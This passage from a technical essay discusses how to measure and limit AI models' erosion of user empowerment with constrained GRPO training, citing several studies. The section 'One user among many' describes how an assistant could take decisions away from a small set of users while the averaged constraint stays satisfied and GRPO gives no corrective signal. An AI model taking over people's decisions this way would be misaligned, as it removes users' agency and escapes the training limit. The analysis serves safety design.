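GRPO's groups of answers can't replace the second step because they show how much the assistant's answers vary for one instruction, while empowerment depends on how the answers change when the instruction changes. With 50 runs per conversation, a batch of 1,000 conversations would take 50,000 runs, and the estimate would still have small-sample bias.

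Sorting the programs is probably the hardest step. Counting every difference in the text makes a person who can choose only variable names appear to have a lot of influence, while counting only test results makes a person who chose between two very different designs appear to have none. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), which trains agents to increase their own empowerment, finds that the results are sensitive to how the agent represents the world and leaves open which representation to use.

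The designer also has to know what the person did. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* names this as a main limitation because its method assumes the assistant has access to the human's actions. A coding tool can record every keystroke, but a chat assistant that advises someone on a job offer sees only the messages, not whether the person then negotiated, accepted or asked a friend.

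Training a network to predict the cost would avoid the repeated runs, but it requires labelled examples. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot arms with a network that predicts contact with obstacles, and applies a Lagrange multiplier to the predicted cost. For each group of four tasks, the network and a world model learned from 750 simulated runs with a collision and 750 without. Runs can be labelled for collisions from their recordings, but not for loss of influence, because a recording contains only the instruction that the person actually gave.

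A designer could instead score behaviour that tends to support or undermine people's control, as *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) does for language-model assistants. It defines human agency as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately through action. It found that assistants gave low-to-moderate support for agency, with large differences between developers and between types of behaviour. Its scores could serve as costs in constrained training. The limit would then apply to behaviour that the benchmark's designers consider harmful, and the connection between those scores and empowerment measured in bits would need a separate test. The results also suggest a tension between supporting agency and the usual training of models to follow instructions.

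A score for a single conversation doesn't capture effects that build up over months. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) suggests watching for people who attempt fewer things on their own, repeatedly hand over decisions they could reasonably make, or become more distressed when the assistant is unavailable. A person could have 2 bits of empowerment in every session and still show all these signs. The paper also warns that task success and user satisfaction don't measure agency, so the usual signals for training assistants would not reveal the problem.

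### One user among many

Constrained GRPO estimates the rate of violations as an average over a batch. As with any floor on an average, protecting some people's options can offset the loss of other people's. If the limit allows an assistant to take over decisions in 1% of conversations, it could do so in every conversation with 1% of its users and never with anyone else. A batch of 1,000 random conversations would then contain about ten violations, which matches the limit, so the multiplier would not tend to rise.

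GRPO makes this case harder to correct. If all the sampled answers to a prompt take the decision away from the user, they have the same cost, so the standardized cost of each is zero. Raising the multiplier then has no direct effect on that prompt, and the assistant could change its behaviour there only by generalizing from prompts where its answers differ. The training signal is therefore missing for the users who never get to decide. A designer could make the costs differ again by including in each group some answers that leave the decision to the user.

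A separate limit for each user would avoid averaging across users, but checking it takes many conversations with the same person. To establish with 95% confidence that one user's violation rate is below 1%, a designer would need about 300 independent conversations with no violations. Limits for groups of similar users need less data from each person, but low violation rates for some members can still offset high rates for others.
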